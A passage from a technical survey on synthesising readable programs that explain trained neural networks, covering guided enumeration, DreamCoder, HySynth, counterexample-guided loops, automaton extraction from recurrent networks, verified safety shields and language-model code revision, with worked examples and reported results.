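Suppose all the options for a hole in the example DSL are equally likely. The even-number rule needs one choice with four options and then four choices with eight options each, so its probability is 1/4 × (1/8)^4, or 1 in 16,384. Counting the rule itself, 2,016 programs are at least this probable, so the search finds the rule by the 2,016th candidate.

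Now suppose a guide adjusts the probabilities using some labelled strings. It assigns a probability of 0.7 to = and 0.1 to each of the other three options for a truth value. For numbers, it assigns 0.2 each to mod, count_a, 2 and 0, and 0.05 to each of the other four options. The rule's probability rises to 0.7 × 0.2^4, or about 1 in 893, and the search finds it by the 108th candidate. If the guide had instead assigned 0.2 to each of the other four number options and 0.05 to the ones the rule needs, the rule's probability would have dropped to about 1 in 229,000. The search would still reach the rule eventually, because no option has a probability of zero.

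Trying programs from most to least probable is the best strategy if the grammar's probabilities are right. In *Scaling Neural Program Synthesis with Distribution-based Search*, Fijalkow, Lagarde and colleagues (2021) measure a search by the expected number of programs it tries until it finds the correct one. This number is the sum of each program's probability times its place in the order, so it is smallest when the most probable programs come first.

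Drawing programs at random from the same grammar can take far more tries than ordered enumeration. A program with probability p takes 1/p draws to find on average, and it is the target with probability p, so it contributes p × 1/p = 1 to the expected number of draws. If there are infinitely many programs, the total is infinite. Fijalkow and colleagues show this on a small grammar where ordered enumeration needs two tries on average. Drawing each program in proportion to the square root of its probability reduces the average to 5.83 draws, the lowest possible with random sampling on that grammar.

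They also developed Heap Search, which builds programs from the bottom up and produces them in order of decreasing probability. For each kind of hole, it keeps a queue of candidate expressions with the most probable first. When it takes an expression from the queue, it adds new versions in which one part has changed to the next most probable option. It can reuse the outputs of smaller expressions, as ordinary bottom-up enumeration does. The grammar already includes the types. For example, it has separate versions of a list operation for lists of numbers, lists of truth values and so on.

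Fijalkow and colleagues tested this on 137 tasks involving lists of numbers, each defined by example inputs and outputs. A neural network set the probabilities for each task. With limits of 100 seconds and a million programs, Heap Search solved 97 tasks. A*, a top-down method that tries the same programs in the same order, solved only 85 because it produced about 6,000 programs a second, compared with almost 39,000 for Heap Search.

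The examples in these tasks came from ordinary functions, and the guiding network learned from programs generated in the same DSL. The network being explained may behave quite differently from randomly generated programs. The guiding network's probabilities could then be poor, and the guarantee about the best search order would be of little use.

### Learning new building blocks

Some programs are too long for either method to find. Library learning can shorten them by making new functions from code that recurs in earlier programs.

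Suppose searches on several networks have found rules such as (count_b mod 2) = 0 and (length mod 2) = 0. The common part is a function that checks whether a number is even. With even(x) in the DSL, the even-number rule for a's becomes even(count_a), which has size 2. The 17-symbol program shrinks to 15:

not (not even(count_a) and not ((count_a = count_b) and (count_a = 1 + 2)))

The extra function also gives the search more options at each hole that needs a truth value. The DSL now has about 1.3 × 10^11 well-typed true-or-false programs of size 15, which take about 37 hours to search at a million a second. Searching size 17 in the original DSL took 56 days, so the new function is worth adding here.

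Ellis, Wong and colleagues (2020), in *DreamCoder*, combined a growing library with a network that guides the search. Their system takes a set of related tasks and repeats three stages:

1. It searches for programs that solve the tasks, in decreasing order of probability, and keeps up to five of the most probable solutions for each.
2. It looks for code that recurs in those solutions and adds the most useful fragments to the library.
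3. It trains the guiding network on solved tasks and on new tasks made by running random programs from the library. The network learns to predict which parts will solve a task from the task's examples.

The second stage tries to minimise the combined length of the library and all the solutions rewritten with it. A function that appears in many solutions shortens them by more than it lengthens the library, which is usually not true of a function that appears only once. Two programs can share an idea without sharing any text, so DreamCoder also considers other ways of writing each solution. In one example, a compact data structure represented about 10^14 of these alternatives with about a million nodes, in minutes.

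Ellis and colleagues estimate that the search's difficulty is roughly breadth^depth, where depth is the size of the program and breadth is the number of high-probability options at each choice. A library reduces the depth but slightly increases the breadth, and the guiding network brings the breadth back down.

After six rounds of learning, DreamCoder took less than ten minutes to find a sorting program from examples of sorted lists. The program takes the largest number, then the second largest, and so on. It has five function calls and uses a function for the nth largest number, which DreamCoder had already built from functions for the maximum and for filtering a list. Written in the original language, the same program has 32 function calls, and Ellis and colleagues estimate that a brute-force search would need more than 10^72 years to find it.

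DreamCoder solved 3.7% of 108 text-editing problems from a program synthesis competition before any learning and 79.6% afterwards, with up to ten minutes for each problem. In every domain, the full system solved more new tasks than versions with no library or no guiding network, and more than type-directed enumeration that ran for 24 hours per task and tested up to 400 million programs. It solved nearly all the tasks in two domains, drawing pictures and building towers of blocks, where no alternative solved more than 60%. Training typically took about a day on 20 to 100 processors.

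These results are about families of ordinary tasks, whereas a single network that follows one rule offers nothing to build a library from. Library learning is more promising when there are many related targets, such as the neurons of one layer or many stretches of one agent's behaviour. Exceptions are another difficulty, because DreamCoder gives no credit to a program that gets any of a task's input-output examples wrong. In the invented example, one exceptional string among the examples would disqualify the even-number rule. The system would need a score that tolerates some errors to find that rule.

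### Probabilities from a language model

DreamCoder has to train a guide for each new domain. A general language model has already been trained on a lot of code, so it may be able to suggest useful parts without further training. *HYSYNTH* (Barke, Anaya Gonzalez and colleagues) uses GPT-4o this way. It gives the model the DSL and a task's input-output examples and has it generate 100 programs. It counts how often each building block appears in them and adds one to every count, so that no block has zero probability. It then turns the counts into a probabilistic grammar and runs a bottom-up enumeration in which a building block with probability p adds −log p, rounded up to a whole number, to a program's size.

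The simple grammar discards most of what the language model has learned about how the parts of a program fit together. Barke and colleagues accept this loss because bottom-up enumeration builds an expression before its place in the program is known. A language model predicts each part from the parts before it, so it can't score such an expression directly.

The samples can be useful even if they are all wrong. Suppose a model answers the invented example ten times with (count_a mod 2) = 1, which accepts exactly the wrong strings. The counts for =, mod, count_a, 2 and 1 go up. The number 0 never appears in the samples but keeps a small probability. If we convert the counts as HySynth does, without the rounding, the search finds the correct rule by the 432nd candidate, compared with the 2,016th when all options are equally likely.

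Barke and colleagues tested HySynth on 299 tasks: 160 puzzles with coloured grids, 70 text-editing tasks and 69 tasks that rearrange arrays of numbers. With ten minutes per task, the results were:

| Method | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o alone, 100 samples | 6% |
| Enumeration with equal probabilities | 40% |
| HySynth | 58% |

The combination did best on the array tasks, where GPT-4o alone solved none and HySynth solved 96%. Barke and colleagues also tried a version that used only the building blocks in the samples. It did worse than unguided enumeration on the grid and array tasks because it often excluded a building block that the solution needed. In the invented example, this version would lose the number 0 and have to write it as something like 1 mod 1.

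The number of samples made little difference. HySynth solved nine fewer text-editing tasks with 10 samples per task than with 100, and in each of the other domains the best and worst sample sizes differed by only two tasks. Sampling 100 programs took between 4 and 20 seconds per task on average, leaving most of the ten minutes for enumeration.

GPT-4o dates from 2024, and newer models write much better code, so the 6% is weak evidence of what a model can do alone today. The comparison between guided and unguided enumeration should be less dated, since better samples should give better probabilities. But Barke and colleagues warn that guided search can be slower than unguided search if the samples contain many irrelevant parts.

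None of the targets was a trained network. A network's outputs could replace the examples without changing the method, but HySynth stops only when it finds a program that fits every example, so it would have the same difficulty with exceptions as DreamCoder. *Large language model enabled program synthesis* (Li, 2025) also combines language models with grammar-based search, but for tasks where the user supplies a formal specification, which a trained network doesn't come with.

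### Imitating agents that play games

The most direct comparison of these methods on trained networks is *Learning of Generalizable and Interpretable Knowledge in Grid-Based Reinforcement Learning Environments* (Eberhardinger, Maucher and Maghsudi, 2023). It uses three agents trained with reinforcement learning, in which a network learns from rewards which action to take. One agent moved through a maze and saw only a 5-by-5 area around itself. The other two played simplified versions of the Atari games Asterix and Space Invaders on a 10-by-10 grid.

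The researchers recorded what each agent saw and did. The recordings run to as many as 1,000 steps, so the researchers cut them into short stretches to be able to find programs at all. They then searched for a program that takes the same actions as the agent throughout a stretch.

The programs are in a typed DSL based on Lisp, a programming language that writes every operation as a function in brackets. A program receives the visible part of the map, and in the maze also the direction the agent is facing, and it must return an action. The main building blocks are:

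| Building block | Takes | Returns |
|---|---|---|
| get | a map and two whole numbers | the object at that position |
| get-game-obj | an object at a position | its kind, such as wall |
| eq-obj? | an object at a position and a kind of object | a truth value |
| eq-direction? (maze only) | two directions | a truth value |
| and, or, not | truth values | a truth value |
| if | a truth value and two options | one of the options |

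A typical program checks whether there is a wall at a certain position, then turns left if there is and moves forward if there isn't. The types exclude many meaningless programs. For example, a program can't compare a horizontal coordinate with a vertical one. At least one argument of eq-obj? must also come from the map, so a program can't compare the constant for a wall with itself.

Eberhardinger and colleagues compared four methods:

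| Method | How it finds programs | Training | Limit on the search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enumeration | most probable first | none | 720 seconds |
| DreamCoder | the same, guided by a network, with a library | 5,000 steps | 720 seconds |
| CodeT5 | a small language model writes them | 50,000 random programs, five passes | 100 programs per stretch in the maze, 500 in the games |
| LibT5 | CodeT5 with a library | the same as CodeT5 | the same as CodeT5 |

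The enumeration used the same DSL as DreamCoder, so comparing the two mainly tests the guiding network. The experiment started with stretches of three steps and moved on to longer ones whenever a method could imitate at least 10% of the current stretches. It stopped after two rounds without progress.

The final test used new recordings of the same agents. A stretch counts as imitated if at least one of a method's programs chooses the agent's action at every step. This is strict, since a program that gets 23 of 24 steps right fails. But it is lenient towards methods that produce many programs, since they get more chances and can use different programs for different stretches. Even a program that always moves forward imitates any stretch in which the agent only walks straight ahead.

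In the maze, enumeration and DreamCoder imitated stretches almost twice as long as the two language-model methods did. All four did about equally well in Asterix, but LibT5 did worse than the other three in Space Invaders. No method imitated stretches longer than about 50 steps, a small part of a full recording.

Eberhardinger and colleagues suggest that language models may be useful when the agent sees a larger area. CodeT5 without a library kept up with the search methods in the two games, but the games differed from the maze in many other ways, and CodeT5 could also write five times as many programs per stretch as in the maze. The researchers caution that such different methods are hard to compare fairly. Two were limited by time and the other two by number of programs, so the results don't show which method makes the best use of equal resources.

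The library helped the language model in the maze but hurt it in both games. LibT5 extracted more functions than DreamCoder in every environment (27 against 17 in the maze), but many of them did nearly the same thing. In Space Invaders, LibT5's programs used library functions even where the original building blocks would have been simpler. The researchers suspect that after each change to the library, the retrained model could no longer write some programs it had managed before. DreamCoder's functions in the maze built on each other more, and one of them used seven earlier ones.

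One of DreamCoder's programs imitates 24 steps in the maze and fits on one line when written with the library. It tests whether the agent is facing one particular direction and uses the answer to pick "goal" or "empty" for a later comparison. It ends by checking a position near the agent to choose between turning left and moving forward. The direction test is odd in an explanation, and it has no effect in the three states that the paper illustrates, where the result is always "empty". It may reflect something the agent does, or it may be an irrelevant part of a program that happened to fit. Eberhardinger and colleagues acknowledge that explanations based on stretches of the agent's steps can be wrong, and they trust programs for longer stretches more.

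### Keeping programs from one search to the next

The enumerations in that experiment restarted from scratch whenever the stretches got longer. Eberhardinger, Rupp and colleagues (2024), in *Unveiling the Decision-Making Process in Reinforcement Learning with Genetic Programming*, tried a method that keeps its earlier programs. Genetic programming maintains a population of programs, here 1,000, and repeatedly changes and recombines the highest-scoring ones. Mutation replaces part of a program with a random part of the same type, and crossover swaps parts of the same type between two programs, so every new program is well-typed. The score rewards programs for imitating more stretches and slightly penalises long programs.

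The follow-up used only the maze. Each method had four processor cores, and the language models also had a graphics card, an NVIDIA RTX 2080 Ti. The team timed how long each method took to work through stretches of three to nine steps. Adding up the stages for each length gives these totals in minutes:

| Method | Finding programs | Training a network | Library learning | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
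| Genetic programming | 9 | none | 5 | 14 |
| Enumeration | 71 | none | 137 | 208 |
| DreamCoder | 71 | 87 | 137 | 295 |
| CodeT5 | 73 | 427 | none | 501 |
| LibT5 | 73 | 427 | 33 | 534 |

Generating training data and learning from it took about 80% or more of the language models' time, because the team retrained them for every new length. Library learning was DreamCoder's most computationally demanding stage, and it ran out of memory unless the team limited it to 50 programs.

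Genetic programming's advantage is smaller than it appears from the total times. It used Stitch, a newer library-learning method that Chaudhuri describes as several orders of magnitude faster than DreamCoder's. The other methods could in principle use Stitch too. Enumeration also ran for the full 12-minute limit at each length from five to nine, so its total time depends partly on the limit the researchers chose. Genetic programming could move on as soon as it had imitated enough stretches. If it had needed the maximum of ten generations at every length, it would have taken 137 minutes, still less than the 208 for enumeration.

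Genetic programming imitated fewer stretches of up to 35 steps than DreamCoder did, but more than the language models did. It did best on longer stretches, and could imitate ones twice as long as DreamCoder could. This fits the idea that programs for shorter stretches are a good starting point for longer ones, but the experiment didn't test that directly by including a version that started afresh each time.

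Library learning again helped only up to a point. It raised the share of short stretches imitated by almost 10% and mostly helped for lengths from 10 to 80 steps, but it made the results worse beyond 80. Without a limit on the number of new functions, the search didn't reach 45 steps. Eberhardinger and colleagues think functions learned from short stretches offer shortcuts that are then hard for the search to escape. If some of the early programs fit for the wrong reasons, the library carries their mistakes into later ones.

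The 2024 paper leaves open how to tell whether a program fits for the right reasons. One partial check is to run the program on the agent's other recordings and look for a state in which the program and the agent choose different actions. Such a state proves that the program does not describe the agent's behavior in general, and the search can add that state to the examples that the next program must match.

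## Refining a program with counterexamples from the network

A search uses counterexample-guided inductive synthesis (CEGIS) when it adds each state where the program and the network disagree to its examples, then looks for a new program. "Inductive" means that the search generalises from examples. Lecture slides from the University of Washington credit the method to a 2006 paper by Solar-Lezama and colleagues. The method was meant for programmers who write most of a program but leave blanks in the difficult places for a computer to fill in.

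### The loop step by step

Solar-Lezama (2012), in *Program sketching*, describes a loop with four steps:

1. Start with one random input and its correct output.
2. Search for a program that gives the correct output on every input collected so far. If there is none, stop.
3. Give the program to a verifier, which looks for an input on which the program is wrong.
4. If the verifier finds one, add it to the collection and go back to step 2. If the verifier proves that there is none, return the program.

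Any of the searches in the last two sections can do step 2. In the invented example, enumeration by size might go as follows, assuming that none of the strings shown is one of the 20 exceptions:

| Round | New string | Smallest program that fits all strings so far | Counterexample |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | abba (accepted) | count_a = count_a | a |
| 2 | a (rejected) | count_a = count_b | ab |
| 3 | ab (rejected) | count_a = 2 | b |
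| 4 | b (accepted) | not (count_a = 1) | aaa |
| 5 | aaa (rejected) | (count_a mod 2) = 0 | only the exceptions |

Five labelled strings are enough to reach the even-number rule, and comparing a candidate with five strings takes much less work than comparing it with 2,047. The sequence of candidates can vary, because several programs of the same size may fit the labelled strings. In round 5, for example, the search could also return count_a = (2 mod length), which fits all five strings. The string "bbb" would then rule it out.

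If the enumeration merges equivalent expressions, each counterexample may also force it to rebuild some that it discarded, as described earlier.

The loop works well if a few inputs are enough to determine the program. Solar-Lezama treats this as an empirical hypothesis and illustrates it with code that removes an element from a linked list. Code that works for the first, middle and last elements, and for a one-element list, will probably work for every list. In a test on the AES cipher, the system worked out more than 1,024 32-bit constants after analysing only 600 candidates.

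The hypothesis fails for lookup tables. When the blank was a table for adding two 4-bit numbers, the loop took 256 rounds, one for each input, because each input reveals only one entry. Jha and Seshia (2015) prove in *A Theory of Formal Synthesis via Inductive Learning* that if the set of possible programs is finite, the loop needs at least as many counterexamples in the worst case as the set's "teaching dimension", which is the number of labelled inputs a perfect teacher would need to single out any program in the set. Better counterexamples wouldn't have helped here, because even a perfect teacher has to reveal every entry of a table whose entries can be arbitrary.

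A network that follows a rule with isolated exceptions is partly a lookup table. In the example, five strings are enough for the loop to find the rule, but it has to find each exception separately.

Some evidence suggests that counterexamples help more than a fixed set of examples. *CounterExample Guided Neural Synthesis* (Polgreen, Abboud and Kroening, 2020) used a neural network to write programs from input-output pairs, so the network did the searching and was not itself being explained. Feeding counterexamples back to the network nearly doubled the number of benchmark problems it solved. Part of the gain may come from the extra attempts, since the version without this feedback stopped after its first set of programs failed.

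### What a network can and can't answer

In the standard loop, the verifier is usually a solver. Polgreen and colleagues describe its task as looking for an input on which the candidate breaks the specification. It either finds one or proves that none exists. Solar-Lezama's system often compares the candidate with a simple reference program in this way, but only for inputs up to a chosen size.

If the reference is a trained network, the solver has to reason about all of the network's arithmetic for every input at once, which is far harder than labelling one input. Jha and Seshia call whatever answers the search's questions an oracle, and they distinguish three queries that matter here:

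- A membership query asks for the label of one input.
- A counterexample query asks whether the oracle has an input on which the candidate is wrong. The oracle may reply that it found none, without proving that none exists.
- A correctness query asks whether the candidate is right. The oracle must either confirm it or supply a counterexample.

Running the network on an input answers a membership query. It can't answer a correctness query, but Jha and Seshia point out that CEGIS only needs counterexample queries, so the loop can run with an imperfect checker. When the checker finds no counterexample, the user has to judge how strongly that suggests the program matches the network.

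### Random testing

The simplest checker runs both the candidate and the network on random inputs and compares their outputs. This is called differential testing. The benchmark CodeARC, covered in a later section, also uses it to check candidates.

We can work out how much a run of passed tests tells us. Suppose the candidate and the network differ on more than a share ε of inputs. The candidate then passes one random test with a probability below 1 − ε, and it passes m independent tests with a probability below

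(1 − ε)^m ≤ e^(−εm).

To push this probability down to δ, we need

m ≥ ln(1/δ) / ε

tests. If the candidate passes them all, we can rule out an error above ε with confidence 1 − δ.

In the invented example, the even-number rule is wrong on 20 of 2,047 strings, so ε is about 0.0098. With δ = 0.05, the formula gives about 306 tests, enough uniform draws for a 95% chance of including at least one of the 20 exceptions.

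The number of draws needed changes if the tester picks a length first, as in the second sampling method described earlier. The tester then needs about 1,690 draws if all 20 exceptions have length 10, but only 52 if they all have length 5. The number also grows quickly as exceptions become rarer. If strings can be up to length 30 and there are still only 20 exceptions, the tester needs about 322 million draws.

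Unlike the bound that Torfah and colleagues used, described earlier, this one doesn't depend on the number of possible programs, because it assumes fresh inputs, drawn after the search has settled on a candidate. Torfah and colleagues used the same sample to choose a program and to judge it, so they had to allow for the chance that one of many bad programs happened to fit. For a search over the 4.8 × 10^12 well-typed programs of size 17, their bound would require about 3,300 inputs instead of 306. However, a loop tests several candidates, and each test is another chance to accept a bad one. To be 95% sure of rejecting every bad candidate out of five, the tester can set δ to 0.01 for each, which raises the requirement to about 470 inputs per candidate.

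Random testing treats the network as a black box, so it works for any architecture. But it is slow at finding rare disagreements between the program and the network, and a checker that uses the network's internal states can sometimes find them much faster.

### Learning an automaton by asking questions

In the study mentioned at the start, Weiss and colleagues built such a checker for recurrent neural networks. A recurrent network reads a string one symbol at a time and updates its state vector, a list of numbers, after each symbol. Their candidates were finite automata, which they generated with L*, an algorithm Dana Angluin published in 1987.

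L* uses membership queries and equivalence queries, which ask whether a proposed automaton matches the target on every string and expect a counterexample if it doesn't. It works out which strings lead to the same state by checking whether they behave alike when the same ending follows them. On the even-number network, again leaving the exceptions aside, it works like this:

1. Ask about the empty string, which the network accepts. This gives the first state.
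2. Ask about each one-letter extension. The network accepts "b", so for now "b" can share the first state. It rejects "a", so "a" needs a second state.
3. Ask about the extensions of "a". The network accepts "aa", which goes back to the first state, and rejects "ab", which stays in the second.
4. Every state now has somewhere to go on both letters, so propose the automaton.

The resulting automaton has one state for an even number of a's and one for an odd number. The letter a switches between them, and b leaves the state unchanged. L* learned the automaton with five membership queries.

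Suppose that "bb" is one of the exceptions, so the network rejects it, and that the equivalence query returns it as a counterexample. L* looks for an ending that separates two strings it had put in the same state. The ending "b" separates the empty string from "b", because the network accepts "b" but rejects "bb". L* therefore splits the first state. It also tests the new ending on all its other strings and ends up with four states.

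The four-state automaton correctly rejects "bb", but it also rejects "aabb", which the network accepts. The error occurs because "aa" leads back to the starting state, so the automaton processes whatever follows as if it were the start of the string. A further counterexample fixes this, and the exact automaton has five states. In general, a single exception of length n adds n + 1 states to the original two, because the automaton has to track whether the string so far matches the exception. Twenty scattered exceptions of length 10 require several dozen states.

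Unlike programs in the example DSL, automata can therefore match any finite list of exceptions exactly, but they have to grow to do so.

### Comparing the automaton with the network's states

To answer equivalence queries, Weiss and colleagues divided the space of possible state vectors into regions. Each region acts as one state of a second, cruder automaton, which they call an abstraction of the network. To find where a letter leads from a region, they took one vector from the region, fed the letter to the network and noted which region the new vector was in.

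The checker explores the abstraction and the L* automaton together, starting from the empty string and trying every letter. Two things can go wrong:

- **The network and the L* automaton label a string differently.** The string is a counterexample, and the checker returns it.
- **Two strings reach the same region but different states of the L* automaton.** L* always proposes the smallest automaton that fits, so some ending must separate the two states. The checker adds that ending to both strings and runs the network on the results. If the network contradicts the L* automaton on either one, that string is a counterexample. Otherwise the network really does treat the two strings differently, so the region was too coarse, and the checker splits it.

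Both outcomes of the second case can occur in the example. At the start, the only region contains both the empty string and "a", but the two-state automaton separates them. The network accepts one and rejects the other, as the automaton predicts, so the region splits. Later, the abstraction may put "aa" and "aab" in one region, while the four-state automaton separates them because adding "b" to each gives "aab", which it accepts, and "aabb", which it rejects. The network accepts both, so "aabb" is a counterexample.

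Every counterexample is genuine, because the checker confirms it with the network. The automaton never has more states than the network's behaviour on strings requires. But the checker can accept a wrong automaton, because the abstraction uses only one sample vector per region. This happened once in 54 extractions on randomly generated languages, when the checker accepted a two-state automaton for a language that needs five states.

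To make this less likely, Weiss and colleagues supplied one accepted and one rejected string in advance and made the first split much finer than later ones. The first split cut the space along the ten dimensions in which the conflicting vectors differed most, producing up to 1,024 regions. Each later split added one region, using a support vector machine, a standard method for drawing a boundary between two groups of points.

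They also found that long counterexamples often made the automaton much larger without making it generalise well, so the checker returns the shortest one available. Jha and Seshia prove that, with unlimited memory, a loop that always gets the smallest counterexample can learn exactly the same programs as one that gets arbitrary counterexamples. Their proof doesn't cover speed, which short counterexamples seem to improve.

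### Results on recurrent networks

Weiss and colleagues tested the method on GRUs and LSTMs, two common kinds of recurrent network. The easiest targets were seven small benchmark languages from earlier work, each over two symbols. One is the rule about even numbers of 0s and 1s from the first section, and the method recovered the other six as quickly as that one.

They then generated random languages that need 5 or 10 states and trained 54 networks on them. Within a 30-second limit, 36 of the extractions recovered exactly the language used in training. Many of the others ran out of time but still produced an automaton close to the network. For example, the three GRUs with 50 units per layer trained on 10-state languages gave automata with 11, 11 and 155 states. On average, these agreed with their networks on at least 99.8% of random strings, even at length 1,000.

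An older method, which divides the state space in advance by cutting every dimension of the state vector into equal intervals, worked much worse. Even with two intervals per dimension, a vector of 50 numbers gives 2^50 regions. The method didn't finish on any of the networks within the limit of 1,000 seconds, and its partial automata often had more than 60,000 states. These automata gave no answer for almost all strings of length 1,000.

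The comparison with random testing used strings of letters and brackets, which the network should accept if the brackets balance. The alphabet had 28 symbols, so a random string of length 4 is "(())" only once in about 615,000 draws. The random tester tried up to 1,000 strings of each length. Each method had 400 seconds to extract an automaton:

| Network | Checker | Agreement on training strings | Deepest nesting handled |
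|---|---|---|---|
| GRU | abstraction | 99.98% | 8 |
| GRU | random testing | 87.12% | 2 |
| LSTM | abstraction | 99.98% | 8 |
| LSTM | random testing | 94.19% | 3 |

For the GRU, the abstraction produced ten counterexamples, each in less than 11 seconds. Random testing found only two, and the second took 33 seconds. Uniform random strings are a weak baseline here, though, because a tester that made small changes to balanced strings would probably have reached more deeply nested brackets sooner.

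The extraction also shows the limits of automata as explanations. L* kept producing an automaton that handled brackets up to some depth, and nearly every counterexample added one more level. No finite automaton can handle every depth. A program with a counter could express the rule in a line or two, so a search in a DSL with counters might have needed only a few counterexamples.

The abstraction relies on a state vector that the network updates after every symbol. A transformer doesn't have one, because it attends to all the earlier tokens directly. L*'s membership queries would work on a transformer unchanged, but its equivalence queries would need another checker, such as random testing. The translation method of Huang and colleagues, described in the first section, doesn't need such queries.

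### Proving that the program is safe

Sometimes the user cares less about matching the network everywhere than about a property the program must have. In *An Inductive Synthesis Framework for Verifiable Reinforcement Learning*, Zhu, Magill and colleagues (2019) studied neural networks that control simulated physical systems. They wanted a program that acts much like the network and provably never lets the system enter an unsafe state.

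One of their systems is a pendulum that a controller has to keep upright. The network receives the angle η and the angular velocity ω, and it outputs a force. The candidate programs come from a sketch with two unknown numbers:

force = θ₁η + θ₂ω.

The search starts with both numbers at zero. It creates two versions by changing them slightly in a random direction and in the opposite direction, then simulates the pendulum under each. It scores each version by how close its forces are to the network's in the states it visits, with a large penalty for any unsafe state. The search then moves the numbers towards the better version, repeating until they settle. For one variant of the pendulum, the result was −12.05η − 5.87ω. This rule is easy to read, since it pushes the pendulum back hard when it leans to one side and is still falling that way.

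To prove that a program is safe, a solver looks for an invariant, a set of states that the system can't leave once it is inside. Zhu and colleagues describe the set with a polynomial E and require that:

- E(s) > 0 for every unsafe state s
- E(s) ≤ 0 for every possible starting state s
- E(s′) ≤ E(s) whenever the program takes the system from state s to state s′

E is zero or negative at the start and never increases, so it can't become positive, and the system can't reach an unsafe state.

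If the solver finds no suitable polynomial, the program may still be safe, and there is no unsafe run to use as a counterexample. Zhu and colleagues instead use a starting state that no proof covers yet. The loop is:

1. Pick a starting state that no proof covers. Begin with the region of all starting states.
2. Fit the sketch to the network on simulations that start in this region.
3. Look for an invariant that covers the region. If there is none, halve the radius of the region around the chosen state and return to step 2.
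4. If there is one, keep the fitted formula as a new branch of the program, to use wherever its invariant holds.
5. Repeat until the invariants together cover every starting state.

The refinement isn't guaranteed to end, since the regions could keep shrinking, but it ended on all 15 benchmarks tested. Eleven of the programs have a single branch, and the others have two to four. Finding a program took between 41 seconds and about 20 minutes, and for the simpler systems, running the network took most of that time.

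The final program can also act as a shield for the network. At each step, the shield predicts the next state. It lets the network act if that state lies inside the invariant and uses the program's action otherwise. The table shows five of the benchmarks, with 1,000 simulated runs of 5,000 steps each:

| System | Unsafe cases, network alone | Branches | Times the shield stepped in | Steps to settle, network with shield | Steps to settle, program alone |
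|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DC motor | 0 | 1 | 0 | 11.9 | 12.2 |
| Pendulum | 60 | 3 | 65 | 44.2 | 58.6 |
| Cart with a pole | 47 | 4 | 1,799 | 681.3 | 1,912.6 |
| Self-driving car | 61 | 1 | 236 | 145.9 | 513.6 |
| Oscillator | 371 | 1 | 93,703 | 693.5 | 1,135.3 |

The shield prevented every unsafe case. Its proof depends on correct equations for the physical system and on the form of the invariant. For the pendulum and the self-driving car, polynomials of degree 2 gave no proof within two hours, while polynomials of degree 4 gave one in less than 25 seconds. For a line of eight cars, degree 4 took nine minutes and degree 8 ran out of time.

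This program explains the network less well than the proof might suggest, because the proof covers only the program's safety and not its agreement with the network. Zhu and colleagues stress that the proof doesn't carry over to the network, which is why they need the shield. *Toward Neural-Network-Guided Program Synthesis and Verification* (Kobayashi, Sekiyama and colleagues, 2021) likewise describes the method as verifying the shield instead of the network. The program and the network can behave quite differently, since the program takes about three and a half times as long as the shielded network to steady the self-driving car. The number of times the shield stepped in doesn't measure agreement either, because the shield lets the network choose a very different force from the program's as long as the next state stays inside the invariant.

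A new branch in the program may not mean that the network switches strategies, because the loop adds a branch when a proof fails to cover some starting state. In the three-branch pendulum program, the first two formulas are nearly the same, roughly −17.3η − 10.1ω and −17.3η − 10.7ω, so the boundary between them probably has more to do with the solver than with the network.

### When the counterexample is the network's mistake

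In the oscillator benchmark, the network made many unsafe decisions, and the penalty for unsafe states led the search to favour safety over closeness to the network. This is appropriate for a shield, but a program meant to explain the network must also describe the network's mistakes, or at least allow for them.

Weiss and colleagues often ran into this problem. Many of their networks seemed perfect, but the checker soon found simple strings that they got wrong, like "25.net" from the first section. In that case, random testing found none in the same 400 seconds. But such strings make the automaton much harder to read.

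One LSTM learned to accept strings in which the digits 1 to 5 appear in order, with letters scattered among them. After 9.5 seconds, L* proposed exactly the automaton for that language. After another 85 seconds, the checker found that the network also accepts "aca11", which is not in the language, and it went on to find more such strings. At the 400-second time limit, the automaton had 118 states and agreed with the network on every training string and on more than 99.9% of random strings.

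The same thing happened with a GRU trained on simple JSON lists. After 3.8 seconds, L* had found an automaton that almost matched the intended language, and after 400 seconds it had found one with 441 states. The larger automata are more faithful to the networks, but few people could learn anything by reading them. For most purposes, the automaton found after 9.5 seconds, together with a list of strings like "aca11", would explain the first network better.

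The loop adds these states because it assumes that an exact answer exists. Jha and Seshia describe this assumption as a difference between formal synthesis and machine learning. Formal synthesis usually treats every label as correct and looks for a program that fits them all, while machine learning tolerates some errors. Weiss and colleagues list L*'s intolerance to noise as a limitation of their method.

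In the invented DSL, an exact loop may never finish. Suppose the network rejects "aab" as an exception but accepts "aba". When the checker returns "aab", the search abandons the even-number rule and looks for a larger program that rejects strings with two a's and one b. Eventually the checker returns "aba". The two strings have the same letter counts, so no program in the DSL can match the network on both, and an enumeration that doesn't detect this will keep trying larger programs forever.

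One remedy is to accept a candidate that differs from the network on only a few random tests. With 1,000 tests and a limit of 2%, the even-number rule would differ on about 10 and nearly always pass. The candidate from round 4, not (count_a = 1), would differ on about 470 and fail.

This error should be measured on random inputs and not on the counterexamples that the loop has collected, because those are inputs on which earlier candidates failed and so are a very biased sample of the network's behaviour. Suppose the collection holds the five strings from the table and all 20 exceptions. The even-number rule fits only 5 of these 25 strings. The opposite rule, (count_a mod 2) = 1, fits the other 20, although it agrees with the network on just 1% of all strings.

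A loop with some tolerance also has to decide whether a counterexample is an isolated mistake or part of a pattern that the program should include. A few more queries can often settle this. If the network accepts "aaabbb" even though it has an odd number of a's, the search can test other strings with three a's and three b's. If the network accepts those too, the program should have a separate branch for them, and if it rejects them, "aaabbb" belongs in a list of exceptions kept next to the program. A later section covers how to choose such queries, including by the information each is expected to provide.

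Enumerative search uses a counterexample only to reject programs, not to locate the error in them. A language model can take the failed program and the counterexample as input and try to repair the code.

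## Language models that propose and revise code

A language model that can repair a failed program can also write the first version, so it can take over the whole job of producing candidates. The researcher supplies examples of the target network's behaviour and a way to score programs. The loop then goes like this:

1. Summarise the target's behaviour in a prompt, usually as a list of inputs and outputs.
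2. Have the language model write one or more programs that would give the same outputs.
3. Run each program and score it against the target. A program that crashes scores zero.
4. Put the best program into a new prompt, together with the inputs on which it did worst.
5. Ask for a revised program and return to step 3, until the budget runs out.
6. Choose among all the programs by their scores on held-out inputs, which never appeared in any prompt.

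This resembles CEGIS, except that each failed program is the starting point for the next one.

### The loop on the invented network

Suppose the prompt lists 200 random strings with the invented network's labels, and the language model first writes a program that accepts strings of even length. That program agrees with the network about half the time. The next prompt includes some of the program's errors, such as "b", which the network accepts, and "ab", which it rejects. The model then writes a program that accepts strings with an even number of a's, which in Python is `s.count("a") % 2 == 0`.

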